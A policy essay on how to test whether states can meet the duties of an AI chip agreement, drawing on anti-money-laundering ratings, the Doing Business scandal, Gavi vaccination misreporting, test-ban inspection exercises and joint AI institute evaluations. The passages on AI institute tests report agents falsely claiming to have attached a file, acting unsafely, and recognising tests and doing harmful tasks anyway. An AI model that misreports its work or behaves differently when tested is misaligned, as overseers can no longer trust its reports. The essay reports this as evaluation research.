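In 2022, the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) published a report on the overall results of its fourth round of evaluations, the first such report it had made public. CoinGeek, a digital currency news site, reports that 76% of countries had satisfactory technical compliance, up from 36% in 2012, but that effectiveness was only 21%. If both figures are shares of countries, then at most 28% of the countries with satisfactory laws also had satisfactory results. This gap between laws and results is wider than the gap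 between AI policy frameworks and evidence that officials had implemented them.

More recent figures on terrorist financing are no better. FATF's 2025 update found major or structural deficiencies in prosecution in nearly 70% of the jurisdictions it had assessed, according to Wealth Professional's *Fragmented rules worldwide heighten the stakes for financial compliance*. Prosecution may be an especially hard test, because it needs police, prosecutors and courts to work together, and a country with few terrorists may have few cases to prosecute.

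A fifth round of evaluations began in 2024 with a revised method. The first two reports came out in December 2025, and FATF (2026) adopted reports on Austria, Italy and Singapore in February and on Canada and Türkiye in June. Too few countries have been assessed so far to tell whether the worldwide gap has narrowed. FATF's *Consolidated assessment ratings* lists the new ratings separately from the old ones, which should discourage people from mistaking a change of method for a change in performance.

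FATF's effectiveness ratings are the judgments of visiting experts, who cannot check them against the true amount of money laundering because nobody knows how much goes undetected. But FATF at least reports these ratings alongside its technical compliance ratings instead of combining the two into a composite score.

### What carries over to AI duties

The health index's failure to predict deaths in 2020 is a weak argument against measuring capacity for an AI agreement. Pandemic deaths depended on people's ages, their willingness to stay at home, the number of hospital beds, and how early infected travelers arrived, so a country whose health ministry had prepared well could still suffer a terrible outcome. Meeting a duty to declare chips depends mostly on one office and the companies and agencies that send it records. Because fewer outside factors affect the result, a good measure of that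 office should have a better chance of predicting it than the health index had of predicting deaths.

These comparisons are a strong argument against using a broad index to test whether a state can meet the duties of an AI agreement. A score that covers skills, infrastructure and online services would have the same problem as the health index, since it might predict performance only to the extent that it measures good government. To learn more, members would need to measure the work of the office responsible for those duties.

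Other duties depend less on a single office. FATF's experience is the better guide for the duty to punish companies, and it suggests that many states will pass the necessary law well before they can enforce it. Trust may matter most for whistleblowing, because a technician who thinks the government is corrupt is unlikely to call its hotline.

None of these comparisons covers a government hiding its own project. Health ministries generally wanted fewer deaths, and finance ministries usually gain little when others launder money.

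Researchers would also have few states to study under an AI agreement. With 183 countries, a correlation of about 0.15 is statistically significant at the usual 5% level. If only 20 members had large data centers, the threshold would be about 0.44, so even the −0.39 that Ledesma and colleagues found would not be significant.

Members could also test readiness scores against routine filings, without waiting for a disaster. Under the draft treaty discussed earlier, each state updates its register at least every 90 days, so 20 states would file about 80 updates a year. A secretariat would have to record each state's readiness score before its first declaration, because assessors who already knew which states had filed badly might mark them down. It could then log how late each update arrived and how far the state's chip counts differed from what inspectors found. Updates from the same state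 would resemble one another, so 80 updates would provide less evidence than 80 independent tests. But after two or three years, members would have direct evidence of whether high-scoring states kept better registers.

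## How governments behave when scores bring money or prestige

Testing readiness scores against routine filings would show how accurate the scores were when officials had little reason to manipulate them. If membership or money later depended on the scores, officials would have more reason to manipulate them, and the scores might become less accurate.

If a higher score would bring a large grant to Southland, the invented state with a busy port, its government might respond in three ways. It might train customs officers to recognize AI chips and start a working register, which would be real reform. It might issue a decree creating a register office but never hire anyone, which would be a change only on paper. Or it might report that the office had inspected 200 importers when it had inspected none. An index that gives credit for documents could reward all three responses equally.

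### Trafficking laws and the fear of a bad grade

The US State Department has graded other countries' efforts against human trafficking every year since 2001. Tier 1 is the best grade and Tier 3 the worst, with a watch list just above Tier 3 since 2004. Kelley and Simmons, in *Politics by Number*, tested whether the grades led countries to make trafficking a crime. In their account, a grade could help campaigners at home demand action, embarrass the minister responsible, and change how investors and donors treat the country.

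Fewer than 10% of states had criminalized trafficking when the grading began, and about 70% had done so roughly a decade later. Many would have acted anyway, since a UN protocol from 2000 requires it. Kelley and Simmons therefore compared graded states with those not yet graded, allowing for ratification of the protocol, civil liberties, women's share of parliament and how many states in the region had already acted. In any given year, a graded state was 3.6 to 3.9 times as likely to pass a full trafficking law. If a similar ungraded state had a 5% chance, a graded state's chance would be about 18% to 20%.

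Bad grades had the strongest effect. Compared with ungraded states, Tier 3 states were 7 to 8 times as likely to act, and states on the watch list were almost 5 times as likely. Tier 1 states were about 3 times as likely, perhaps because they wanted to keep their grade. Tier 2 states, safely in the middle, responded least. US law has linked aid to the grades since 2004, but sanctions have rarely followed. States that received no US aid responded too, so embarrassment itself seems to have mattered.

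The main worry is selection, because the State Department at first graded only countries where it had reliable information on at least 100 cases. Growing concern about trafficking might have led a government both to produce that information and to pass a law. The results hold up when Kelley and Simmons leave out EU countries or the first four years of the report, but they accept that the statistics cannot prove causation. A similar grade could probably speed up laws that compel companies to report their chips, but the study does not show whether anyone would enforce them, because it counted laws rather than prosecutions.

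### Reforms chosen for the ranking

The World Bank's Doing Business index ranked countries by how quickly and cheaply a company could deal with official rules. In *The Power of Ranking*, Doshi, Kelley and Simmons (2019) studied four measures of starting a business before and after the Bank first ranked every country in 2006. After allowing for the existing trend, costs were about 5% lower once the rankings began and the number of procedures was about 2% lower, but both results were only marginally significant. The number of days and the minimum capital showed no clear break from the trend. Doshi and colleagues call the effects modest. Because the Bank ranked every country at once, there was no unranked group for comparison, and other changes around 2006 could have caused the drops.

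The steps governments took to prepare are better evidence of intent. More than 50 set up or designated committees that used the index to plan reforms. Between 2007 and 2014, their countries made 2.7 reforms a year and rose 11 places on average, while other countries made 1.2 and fell 13 places. Countries with committees also gained about twice as many places per reform. The committees probably picked reforms that would raise their countries' rankings, though a government that can run a good committee may also carry out better reforms. Doshi and colleagues take no position on the quality of the reforms.

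In India, Prime Minister Narendra Modi promised to raise the country from 130th place in the World Bank's Doing Business index to 50th, and later to 30th. A government department drew up 46 proposals that followed the index's components almost exactly. The government cut the time to register a business from 27 days to one, put license applications online and started ranking India's states. India later climbed 30 places in a single year. If registration really takes a day, entrepreneurs benefit whatever the motive. But Indian officials also lobbied the Bank's team for a better score, which doesn't help entrepreneurs.

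Governments have some reason to fear a low rank. Doshi and colleagues gave 150 American investment professionals the same economic facts about an unnamed country. On a seven-point scale, those also told it ranked 130th were about one point less willing to recommend investing than those given no rank. A rank of 30th made no significant difference compared with no rank. As with trafficking, avoiding a bad rating may matter more to a government than earning an excellent one.

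### Looking like a working state

Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews (2012), in *Looking Like a State*, are much less hopeful about reform under outside pressure. They describe "isomorphic mimicry", in which a government copies the outward form of institutions that work elsewhere to hide that its own don't function. Donors want to see progress, and new laws and agencies are visible. If donors reward them, an agency can survive without doing its job, and its leaders have little reason to attempt anything harder. Pritchett and colleagues call this a capability trap.

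The trap gets worse when outsiders see the new agency and give it more work than it can handle, which the paper calls "premature load bearing". An AI agreement could easily overload an agency in this way. Under the draft treaty discussed earlier, a national authority created last month would have 120 days to find and register every cluster above 16 chips.

Indian schools are one of the paper's cases. A 1996 survey of government schools in several Indian states, led by the economist Jean Drèze, found that 48% of teachers in rural areas were absent. A count of schools or of teachers on the payroll would not have shown this. The survey documents form without function, but it does not show that a donor or a rating caused it. That part of the argument is harder to test because researchers cannot see what a government would have done without the reward.

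Doing Business is closer to a readiness index. Its measures mostly recorded formal rules, and Doshi and colleagues cite a comparison of them with the World Bank's own surveys of companies. Some companies in countries that ranked low on construction permits got their permits faster than companies in countries that ranked higher. A reform that improved the written rules could therefore raise a country's rank without shortening anyone's wait.

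However, a state often needs a law or an agency in place before it can get results. Kelley and Simmons argue that an anti-trafficking law is easier to pass than to enforce, but that passing it often makes enforcement possible. ODI, a British think tank, points out that mimicry in biology gives the mimic an advantage, and that the term became negative only when development experts adopted it. An agency that copies a foreign model to win approval may also gain the budget and legal standing it needs to do real work later. On this view, the wide gap between anti-money-laundering laws and their results could exist partly because results take time to follow.

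When a law passes, nobody can yet tell whether it is a first step or a facade, so members of an AI agreement would have to check again after a year or two. For example, two governments might each create a register office in 2027. By 2029, one office might have a dozen staff, have demanded records from 300 importers, and have fined a company that refused, while the other has only a director and a website. Work that earns no points, such as correcting old entries that no assessor had asked about, would be especially good evidence that the law was a real first step.

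A secretariat could also track all the new authorities as a group. A new law would deserve substantial credit as an early sign if 80% of them had used their powers within two years, but little if only 20% had. Two years may be too short for the weakest states, though. Devpolicy's *Isomorphic mimicry* (2011), a commentary on an earlier paper by Pritchett and colleagues, stresses that the quality of governance very rarely improves quickly. For those states, a growing staff and a first few inspections may be all that members can reasonably expect by then.

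### Vaccination counts and payment per child

Gavi, an international alliance that funds vaccination in poorer countries, used to pay governments $20 for each additional child they reported as having received three doses of the diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis vaccine. *Tracking progress towards universal childhood immunisation and the impact of global initiatives* (Lim, Stein and colleagues, 2008) compared these reports with household surveys.

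| | Official reports | Surveys |
|---|---|---|
| Additional children vaccinated in 51 paid countries | 13.9 million | 7.4 million |
| Payments for them | $290 million (actual) | $150 million (estimated) |
| Worldwide coverage when Gavi began | 81% | 69% |
| Worldwide coverage in 2006 | 90% | 74% |

The official count is far above even the top of the survey range, 9.2 million children. Payment cannot explain the whole gap, because official figures were already 12 points higher than survey figures when Gavi began. The better evidence that payment mattered is that the gap widened significantly with the payments, after Lim and colleagues allowed for differences between countries and years. According to their institute, IHME, 16 of the 51 countries reported more than twice the increase that surveys showed, while eight reported too small an increase. Niger and Mali reported coverage of nearly 100%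 when surveys put it closer to 50%.

Some of the gap between official counts and surveys may be innocent. The Center for Global Development, a US think tank, noted that parents forget doses, which makes surveys too low, and that health workers sometimes vaccinate the same child twice, which makes official counts too high. Health workers may also record injections they did not give, because ticking a box is easier. David Bishai of Johns Hopkins called the pattern "suggestive, but not conclusive", according to HealthDay's *Independent Audit of Global Child Immunizations Urged*. Development Today's *GAVI halts reward payments. Study reveals bogus vaccine reporting* (2008) reported that Gavi froze its payments in response.

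A later study makes the payment explanation less certain. If money had inflated the DTP count, it should have been further from the truth than the counts for vaccines that earned nothing. Dolan and MacNeil (2017), in *Comparison of inflation of third dose diphtheria tetanus pertussis (DTP3) administrative coverage*, checked this with 71 surveys of children from 2009 to 2013. The typical gap between reported and surveyed coverage was 27 percentage points for the third DTP dose and between 26 and 30 for the others. The study does not refute Lim and colleagues, because its data come from after the freeze and a clerk who invents a clinic visit may record several vaccines at once. But it suggests that much of the overcounting had other causes, such as wrong estimates of the number of children.

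The program may also have increased vaccination. *Has Gavi lived up to its promise?* used survey data, which governments had no financial reason to inflate, and estimated that DTP vaccination rose by about 8 percentage points in countries eligible for Gavi's help. A reward can apparently increase both vaccinations and false reports.

Sandefur and Glassman (2014), in *The Political Economy of Bad Data*, separate governments that mislead donors from governments that are themselves misled. Their example of the first is the Gavi scheme, which they estimate led to a 5% overestimate of vaccination coverage across 41 African countries, according to the Center for Global Development's *Why African Stats Are Often Wrong*. Their example of the second is primary education. When African governments abolished school fees and began paying schools a grant per pupil, the gap between official and survey figures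 for enrollment grew by roughly 10 percentage points, from 2.4. Head teachers could get more money by adding names to the roll, and the ministry could then publish the inflated total in good faith.

A national chip register could go wrong in the same way. If an agreement subsidized each registered chip, a data center might keep listing chips that had broken or been sold, and even an honest authority would pass the list on. Reviewers who only examined the authority's procedures might not notice, so somebody would have to count the chips at the site.

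Official vaccination figures became less reliable even after Gavi froze the payments. The Center for Global Development's *Routine Vaccination Data Is Becoming Systematically Biased Toward Optimism* found that the WHO and UNICEF adjusted the figures from low-income countries by less than one percentage point on average in 1999, but were cutting them by six points by 2017. The paper does not establish why, and the two agencies may simply have become stricter.

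### The end of Doing Business

With vaccines, the people being paid supplied the doubtful numbers. At the World Bank, staff who compiled the ranking altered the data themselves.

An earlier dispute began in January 2018, when the Bank's chief economist, Paul Romer, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the Bank had manipulated its ranking to hurt Chile's socialist government. He then retracted the claim. In *Why the World Bank Should Ditch the "Doing Business" Rankings*, Sandefur and Wadhwa thought the conspiracy theory was probably not credible, but they also distrusted the index's numbers.

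The World Bank suspended its Doing Business report in August 2020 because of irregularities in the 2018 and 2020 editions. That December, it published a review that found improper changes to the data of four countries. China should have ranked 85th in the 2018 edition, not 78th. In the 2020 edition, Saudi Arabia should have ranked 63rd, not 62nd. Azerbaijan should have ranked 28th, but the changes lowered it to 34th. The United Arab Emirates kept its rank after the correction.

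The Bank also hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. In its September 2021 report, the firm found that the office of the Bank's president and the Bank's then chief executive, Kristalina Georgieva, had pressured staff over China's rank. At the time, the Bank was asking its members, including China, for more capital. Georgieva rejected the findings about her role. The Bank abolished the index the same month the report came out.

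The World Bank Independent Evaluation Group's *The Development Effectiveness of the Use of Doing Business Indicators* lists the World Economic Forum's Global Competitiveness Index among several indices that used Doing Business indicators, so an altered figure could spread to other rankings through no fault of their makers.

The Bank's replacement, Business Ready (B-READY), first appeared in October 2024 and covered 50 economies. It gives separate scores for regulations, public services and how efficiently things work in practice, but no overall rank. It surveys companies as well as experts, so a country can score well for its rules and badly for what happens when a company applies for a permit. A ministry can publish a decree more easily than it can influence thousands of companies' answers. Dropping the overall rank helps less than it seems, because journalists can average the three scores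 and rank the countries themselves.

None of these changes removes the pressure on an index maker that depends on the states it rates. The secretariat of an AI agreement would face the same pressure if its largest contributor were about to get a bad score. It could at least log every change made after data collection closed, including who made it and why, and let an outside auditor read the log.

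### AI and cybersecurity ranks

Officials often talk publicly about their country's rank. Doshi and colleagues collected 51 English-language news stories from 2016 that cited high-ranking officials from 26 countries on Doing Business, and officials from half the countries named a target rank. Kazakhstan's economy minister promised to reach the top 30, a goal set by the president. Kazakhstan had one of the reform committees, and the World Bank Independent Evaluation Group lists it among the countries credited with the most reforms. In Indonesia, which wanted to reach the top 40, a minister said openly that the government had written a regulation in response to the Bank's survey.

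AI readiness ranks get similar publicity. News reports presented the ranks of the Philippines, Türkiye and Egypt in the Government AI Readiness Index as achievements, and ministries can now submit evidence to try to improve their rank. Albanian officials often updated their country's entry in the Estonian cybersecurity index before Albania came first, but that may just be good record-keeping, which the index is meant to encourage.

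It is harder to show that a government adopted an AI or cybersecurity policy specifically to raise its rank. Jamaica rose in the AI ranking after publishing a strategy, but a government can have many other reasons to publish one. Proving motive would require evidence more like the Indonesian minister's remark or India's list of reforms matched to the index.

The case that AI and cybersecurity rankings are distorted still rests on incentives. Researchers have measured distortion in vaccination and school enrollment figures, because surveys gave them a second count to compare, and the World Bank's review documented specific changes to its data. Researchers have measured the spread of anti-trafficking laws, but not how many of those laws have no practical effect.

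ITU publishes each country's five pillar scores, so anyone can test for inflated results by adding up the scores and counting how many countries fall just above and just below the 95 points needed for the top tier. If twelve countries scored between 95 and 96 but only two between 94 and 95, someone probably raised borderline scores to reach the cutoff. Governments may have contested their results, or ITU staff may have given them the benefit of the doubt. A smooth spread would be mildly reassuring, though it could not rule out exaggeration by countries far from the cutoff.

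### If a score decided membership or aid

Some aid already depends on scores. According to Kelley and Simmons, the Millennium Challenge Corporation, a US government agency, selected countries using 17 indicators from outside organizations and helped only those above the median. Since outsiders produce the indicators, a government cannot simply submit a false score, but it has a reason to pass whatever laws they count.

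An AI agreement could create incentives in both directions, depending on what the score decided.

| What the score decides | Who gains by overstating capacity | Who gains by understating it |
|---|---|---|
| Admission | A state just below the threshold that wants access to chips | A state that wants an excuse to stay out |
| Aid to build institutions | An agency that must show results to keep its grant | A state just above the cutoff for help |
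| Lighter duties for weak states | Almost nobody | A state with chips it would rather not count |
| Frequency of inspections | A state that wants fewer visits | Almost nobody |

Consider a state that would fail an honest admission test. Let B be the value of membership to it, F the penalty if inspectors catch it exaggerating, and p the chance that they do. Exaggerating pays if:

(1 − p) × B > p × F

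If the penalty for exaggerating is twice as large as the value of membership, inspectors have to catch at least a third of exaggerators to make honesty the better choice. But if the only penalty is rejection, exaggeration pays unless detection is certain, because the state would have failed the honest test anyway. Members would need to impose a further penalty, such as a ban on reapplying for several years.

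Understating capacity is harder to catch than overstating it. A working register is hard to fake when an inspector asks to search it, but officials can easily pretend to have lost a file or take a week to answer a letter. In public health, it seemed reasonable to believe governments that admitted to having almost no capacity. It would no longer be reasonable if the admission brought in money or excused a state from reporting its chips.

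Many states would want both admission and aid. Southland might say in its application that its customs service is fully functioning and, a month later, ask for money because its customs officers have no training. If the same people read both files, they could spot the contradiction.

Members could also reward accuracy instead of capacity. A grant could depend on how closely a state's declared chip count matched what inspectors found, so that a state with 900 chips would earn as much as one with 90,000 if both declared them correctly. A state would then gain nothing by overstating or understating its chips at any site the inspectors visited, but it could still leave out a site they did not know about.

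## Exercises that test capacity directly

Members of an AI agreement could also ask a state to carry out a duty while outsiders watch. A government can raise its score by passing a law or inflating a figure, but it would find it much harder to fake getting a foreign team into a server hall by a set hour. Arms control and public health bodies have run such exercises for years. Many of these exercises test the inspectors, though, and those held under an AI agreement would also need to test the state.

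### Practice inspections and outbreaks

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty would ban all nuclear test explosions, but it is not in force. Once it is, up to 40 inspectors could search as much as 1,000 square kilometers for signs of a suspected test. The treaty's organization in Vienna, the CTBTO, cannot carry out a real inspection until then, so it practices with large simulations called Integrated Field Exercises. It held these in Kazakhstan in 2008, Jordan in 2014 and Namibia in 2026.

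Arms Control Association's *Did Maridia Conduct a Nuclear Test Explosion?* describes an exercise in Jordan in which 40 inspectors investigated whether a fictional state had carried out a nuclear test. They used 15 of the 17 techniques permitted by the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT). They began with overflights, visual searches and seismic sensors, moved on to magnetic and electrical measurements, and narrowed the search to one small area, where they found traces of the radioactive substances that a nuclear explosion leaves. The exercise took four years to prepare, according to CTBTO's *Largest-ever CTBT on-site inspection exercise concludes successfully* (2014).

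John Walker, the head of the evaluation team, concluded preliminarily that the exercise had succeeded on its own terms and improved on the 2008 exercise, Inter Press Service reported. The CTBTO's chief, Lassina Zerbo, said it had shown that trying to hide a nuclear explosion was hopeless. One success in a scenario that the CTBTO designed cannot support Zerbo's claim. Estimating how often inspectors would miss a real test would take many searches, including some in places where nothing had happened.

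The Namibian exercise ran from 10 October to 20 November 2026. It involved about 250 experts, including external evaluators and stand-in inspectors nominated by signatory states, according to Xinhua's *Namibia hosts first African nuclear test verification exercise* (2026). Hartman's *N$150m nuclear field exercise kicks off in Erongo* (2026) reported that the teams searched about 900 square kilometers for planted sites. Planting sites is a good design because evaluators who know where the sites are can count how many the inspectors miss. After the Jordan exercise, the CTBTO and its members planned to spend a year analyzing the lessons, so a full evaluation of the Namibian exercise may not be ready until late 2027.

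These exercises test the inspectorate. In Jordan, officials played the inspected state, and the host governments mainly provided the land. Namibia did have to receive about 150 tonnes of equipment by sea and air, which is closer to what a member would have to do under an AI agreement, but the exercise was not meant to grade its customs service. An AI inspectorate would also start with less information, because seismic sensors can show test-ban inspectors roughly where to look, while a hidden cluster of chips produces no seismic signal.

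Britain and Norway paid more attention to the host's side. In 2007, they began working on how a state without nuclear weapons could check that a nuclear-armed state was dismantling a warhead, without learning how to build one. In a 2009 exercise in Norway, they swapped roles, with Norwegians playing the nuclear-armed hosts and British experts playing the inspectors. A cobalt source stood in for the warhead's nuclear material. The hosts controlled what the inspectors saw, and a jointly developed detector showed them only a green or red light, not its readings. In 2010, Norwegian inspectors practiced at a British site.

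The trials tested procedures on both sides and did not rate either country. Data center escorts would face a similar problem, since they would have to let inspectors count chips without showing them a customer's code.

The World Health Organization's simulation exercises come closest to testing a state's capacity directly. They range from tabletop discussions to field exercises in which staff move real equipment. In the Western Pacific, the regular Exercise Crystal tests whether the WHO can reach each country's national focal point, and whether the focal point can assess and report an invented health event. An AI secretariat could test a national authority in nearly the same way with little more than phones and email. In the WHO's larger Exercise Polaris, in April 2025, more than 15 countries spent two days responding to a fictional virus. This tested both the WHO's arrangements for coordinating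 emergency workers and the countries' own.

Countries' records of exercising their response plans had no significant link with COVID-19 deaths. A country can hold an exercise that goes badly, so a secretariat would have to record what went wrong in each exercise as well as when it took place.

### Joint tests by AI institutes

Governments have also run joint exercises on AI, but these test methods for evaluating models. The group behind them, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until December 2025, when the UK became its coordinator, according to the British Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK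 and the United States; China is not a member.

In the first test, in late 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes gave the same model the same school math problems. Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) reports that Singapore measured 89.9% accuracy, the UK 94.8% and the United States 96.4%. The institutes shared their code and traced the gap to differences in how their software extracted the final answer from the model's text and in the limits they set on the length of its reasoning. Singapore's corrected figure was 96.2%. On a reading test, the scores ranged from 73.3 to 82.7 because the institutes had deliberately written different instructions for the model.

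Three governments counting the same chips could reach different totals for mundane reasons, such as whether they include spares in a storeroom. Members would need to agree on counting rules before treating a discrepancy as a sign of incompetence or cheating.

The second round covered ten languages. Singapore ran the tests, and each institute had people review the answers in its own languages, according to *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026).

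Every member except the United States took part in the third round, on AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes two strands. One, led by Singapore, tested whether agents would commit fraud or leak sensitive information. The two agents behaved safely in about 46% and 23% of tasks on average. Models that served as judges disagreed with human reviewers in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on the judge and the language, and were usually more lenient. The other strand, led by the UK, tested hacking skills. One task description named the wrong file, which directly caused four of ten attempts at that task to fail. An assessor who sends a state a request with the wrong site code could likewise record a failure that is not the state's fault.

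In the latest test, from June 2026, Singapore and South Korea agreed on 12 office-style tasks, such as sending welcome emails without revealing passwords. Each country's institute then built its own test system and ran the same three agents. The table shows the share of runs that were both fully correct and fully safe, as reported in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026).

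| Agent and tasks | Singapore's system | South Korea's system |
|---|---|---|
| A, Singapore's tasks | 16.7% | 15.0% |
| B, Singapore's tasks | 58.3% | 35.0% |
| C, Singapore's tasks | 23.3% | 26.7% |
| A, South Korea's tasks | 21.4% | 20.0% |
| B, South Korea's tasks | 36.4% | 31.7% |
| C, South Korea's tasks | 19.2% | 18.3% |

In five of the six pairs, the two scores are within five points of each other. In the sixth, agent B on Singapore's tasks, they differ by 23 points. Nearly all of that gap is in correctness, since B's runs were almost always safe on both systems. The systems differed in how the agent questioned a simulated user, which software tools it had and when a run was cut short, but Baek and colleagues do not establish which difference mattered.

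They also found that agents sometimes reported work they had not done. In one email, an agent said the employee handbook was attached when it had attached nothing. An assessor testing a government should likewise inspect the server hall rather than rely on a letter confirming that it is open.

Taking part in these tests is better evidence of technical skill than membership alone. Kenya's institute, for example, wrote ten fraud tasks and the tools for them. But Singapore ran the main fraud and leakage tests for everyone, so participation does not show that each institute could have run them on its own. None of the rounds tested whether a government can find chips, file a declaration or admit an inspector. The network completed its first best-practice guide in July 2026, and its next guides will cover agents in particular, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation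 best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

### A declaration drill

Suppose Northland, the invented state with four large data centers and 40 small clusters, scores 88 out of 100 on a readiness index. Before admitting it, the secretariat asks it to declare all its AI chips within 30 days. Inspectors then visit a site at 48 hours' notice.

| Day | What happens | What members learn |
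|---|---|---|
| 1 | The request goes to an official who left months ago, and a colleague replies on day 5 | Nobody keeps the contact details current |
| 6 | The authority asks companies for chip counts, and a foreign cloud company refuses | The reporting law covers only domestic firms |
| 20 | Customs sends import records that list all servers under one code | Customs cannot pick out AI chips |
| 30 | A declaration of 25 sites arrives on time | The office can merge records and meet a deadline |

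The declaration covers three of the large data centers and 22 of the small clusters. That is 87% of Northland's computing power but only 57% of its sites. Satellite images reveal the missing large one, which belongs to the foreign company and holds 12,000 chips. To check for smaller omissions, the secretariat takes 20 Northland sites at random from chip makers' sales records and finds 12 of them in the declaration. It can then estimate the total:

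Estimated sites = declared sites × sites sampled ÷ sampled sites found in the declaration = 25 × 20 ÷ 12 ≈ 42

The true number is 44. Ecologists use this method to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping. It assumes that a site on one list is no more likely than any other site to be on the other. Big buyers are easy for everyone to find, so the estimate will tend to be too low, and smuggled chips may be on neither list.

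The secretariat next gives notice of a visit to the 25,000-chip data center. Northland issues visas within ten hours and the inspectors reach the gate on time, but customs holds their instruments because no official has the power to waive the import paperwork. They can still read serial numbers, so they choose 100 from the register and look for the chips, which can expose entries for chips that are gone. They then choose 100 chips in the hall and look for them in the register, which can expose chips that nobody listed. Four registered chips are missing. All four had been replaced under warranty, so the register evidently does not keep up with repairs.

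Northland's score of 88 may well be a fair summary of its laws and institutions. But members now know that it needs to amend its reporting law, give customs a separate code for AI chips and let an official waive import paperwork, none of which should be very expensive.

The drill's deadlines also need care because they differ from those in the draft treaty discussed earlier, which allows 120 days for the first register but only 24 hours to open a suspect site. A state that fails the drill's 30-day register test might still meet the treaty's deadline, while one that opens a site within 48 hours might still be too slow for the treaty.

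### Eight tests in place of an average

A drill like this can be extended to all eight duties of an AI agreement. The tasks and pass marks below are illustrative, and members would have to adjust them after trial runs.

| Duty | Task | Evidence | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register chips | Find all clusters above the limit | Comparison with 20 sites from sales records | At least 18 of the 20 are in the register |
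| Compel companies | Demand records from three firms that the secretariat picks, one of them foreign-owned | Dated orders and replies | All reply within 14 days, or the authority starts penalty proceedings |
| Declare accurately and on time | File a trial declaration and answer five follow-up questions | Filing times and a count at one site | On time, answers within five days, count within 1% |
| Admit inspectors | Receive a team at a site the secretariat picks | Times at the airport, customs and the gate | Team and instruments are inside by the deadline on three visits |
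| Control exports | Screen cargo that includes five mislabeled test crates | Customs log | Officers stop at least four crates |
| Protect data | Guard a dummy file against hired testers | Testers' report and access logs | Nothing leaks, or staff notice within a day and fix the fault |
| Receive whistleblowers | Handle a report from a volunteer at a company | Reply time and a list of who saw the name | Reply within a week, and the company never learns the name |
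| Punish breaches | Investigate a staged breach up to the request for a search warrant | Case file, plus a real case from a related field | Evidence secured within ten days, and a past penalty that exceeded the gain |

Each state would take only the tests relevant to it, so Southland would take the export test but not the one on protecting customers' data. Each test would have its own result, so a good declaration could not make up for a locked gate at an inspection. A state that failed a test would get help with that duty and then retake the test, much as an IAEA mission leads to recommendations and a follow-up.

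The last row is the weakest because courts cannot convict a company of a staged crime. A simulation can test the investigators, but not whether judges will act against a powerful firm. A real case from tax or environmental law is only a rough substitute.

### Objections to testing by exercise

Cost is the most obvious drawback of such exercises. According to Kimball's *CTBTO Conducts Major Field Exercise*, the Jordanian exercise cost an estimated $10.3 million, including contributions in kind. The Namibian one cost 150 million Namibian dollars. But those exercises moved hundreds of people and a field laboratory into a desert, while a chip inspection might need six people for a week. Even if each inspection drill cost $200,000, members could run about 50 for the price of the exercise in Jordan. They could also begin with the cheapest tests, such as an unannounced phone call, and send a team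 only if the result would affect a decision. The UK AI Security Institute reports that France's AI institute gives similar advice to evaluators with limited resources.

A government might also rehearse. This is partly welcome, because a customs service gets better at clearing instruments with practice. But officials might prepare only one showpiece site, so the secretariat should choose the site and the date itself. Officials will still usually know that they are in a test. Some of the AI agents that Seah and colleagues studied also recognized that they were being tested, and a few carried out a harmful task while warning against doing it in real life. A government could do the reverse and behave well only in the drill. Once an agreement is running, the secretariat could mix drills with real requests so that officials cannot tell them apart. No drill can show whether a government would let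 inspectors in during a political crisis, or whether it is hiding a site of its own.

Small samples are a more technical problem, but a manageable one. One successful visit is statistically compatible with a success rate as low as 5%. Three successes out of three raise that lower limit to about 37%, and ten out of ten raise it to 74%. In one benchmark from the hacking tests, the two agents had mixed results across attempts on 57% and 49% of the tasks, so a single try would often have misled the testers. The registration test is more reliable because it has 20 items. A state whose register covers 95% of sites would pass about 92% of the time, and one that covers 70% would pass about 4% of the time. At 85% coverage the chance is about 40%, so borderline states should be tested on a second sample.

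Inspectors might see secrets during a drill. The British and Norwegian trials suggest starting with a stand-in. A host could fill a hall with ordinary servers and dummy data, and practice its restrictions there before letting inspectors near a real customer's work. The results are sensitive too, since a public report that Southland's officers missed three of five crates would help smugglers. Members could publish the method and whether the state passed, and keep the details confidential. Canada's AI institute similarly recommends that AI evaluators be open about their methods but not about dangerous details.

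Finally, a state may lose a capacity after demonstrating it. Twelve years separated the exercises in Jordan and Namibia, long enough for many of the trained staff to leave. One aim of the Namibian exercise, according to Summers and Bramnik's *On-Site Inspection Integrated Field Exercise in 2026 (IFE26)*, is to show that existing capabilities have survived. Under an AI agreement, a pass could expire after two years, or sooner if the authority lost its director or much of its staff. A state would need fewer retests on duties it performs regularly, such as updating a register every 90 days, because each update is itself a test. The secretariat could save its drills for duties that a state may not have to perform for years, such as opening a suspect site at short notice.
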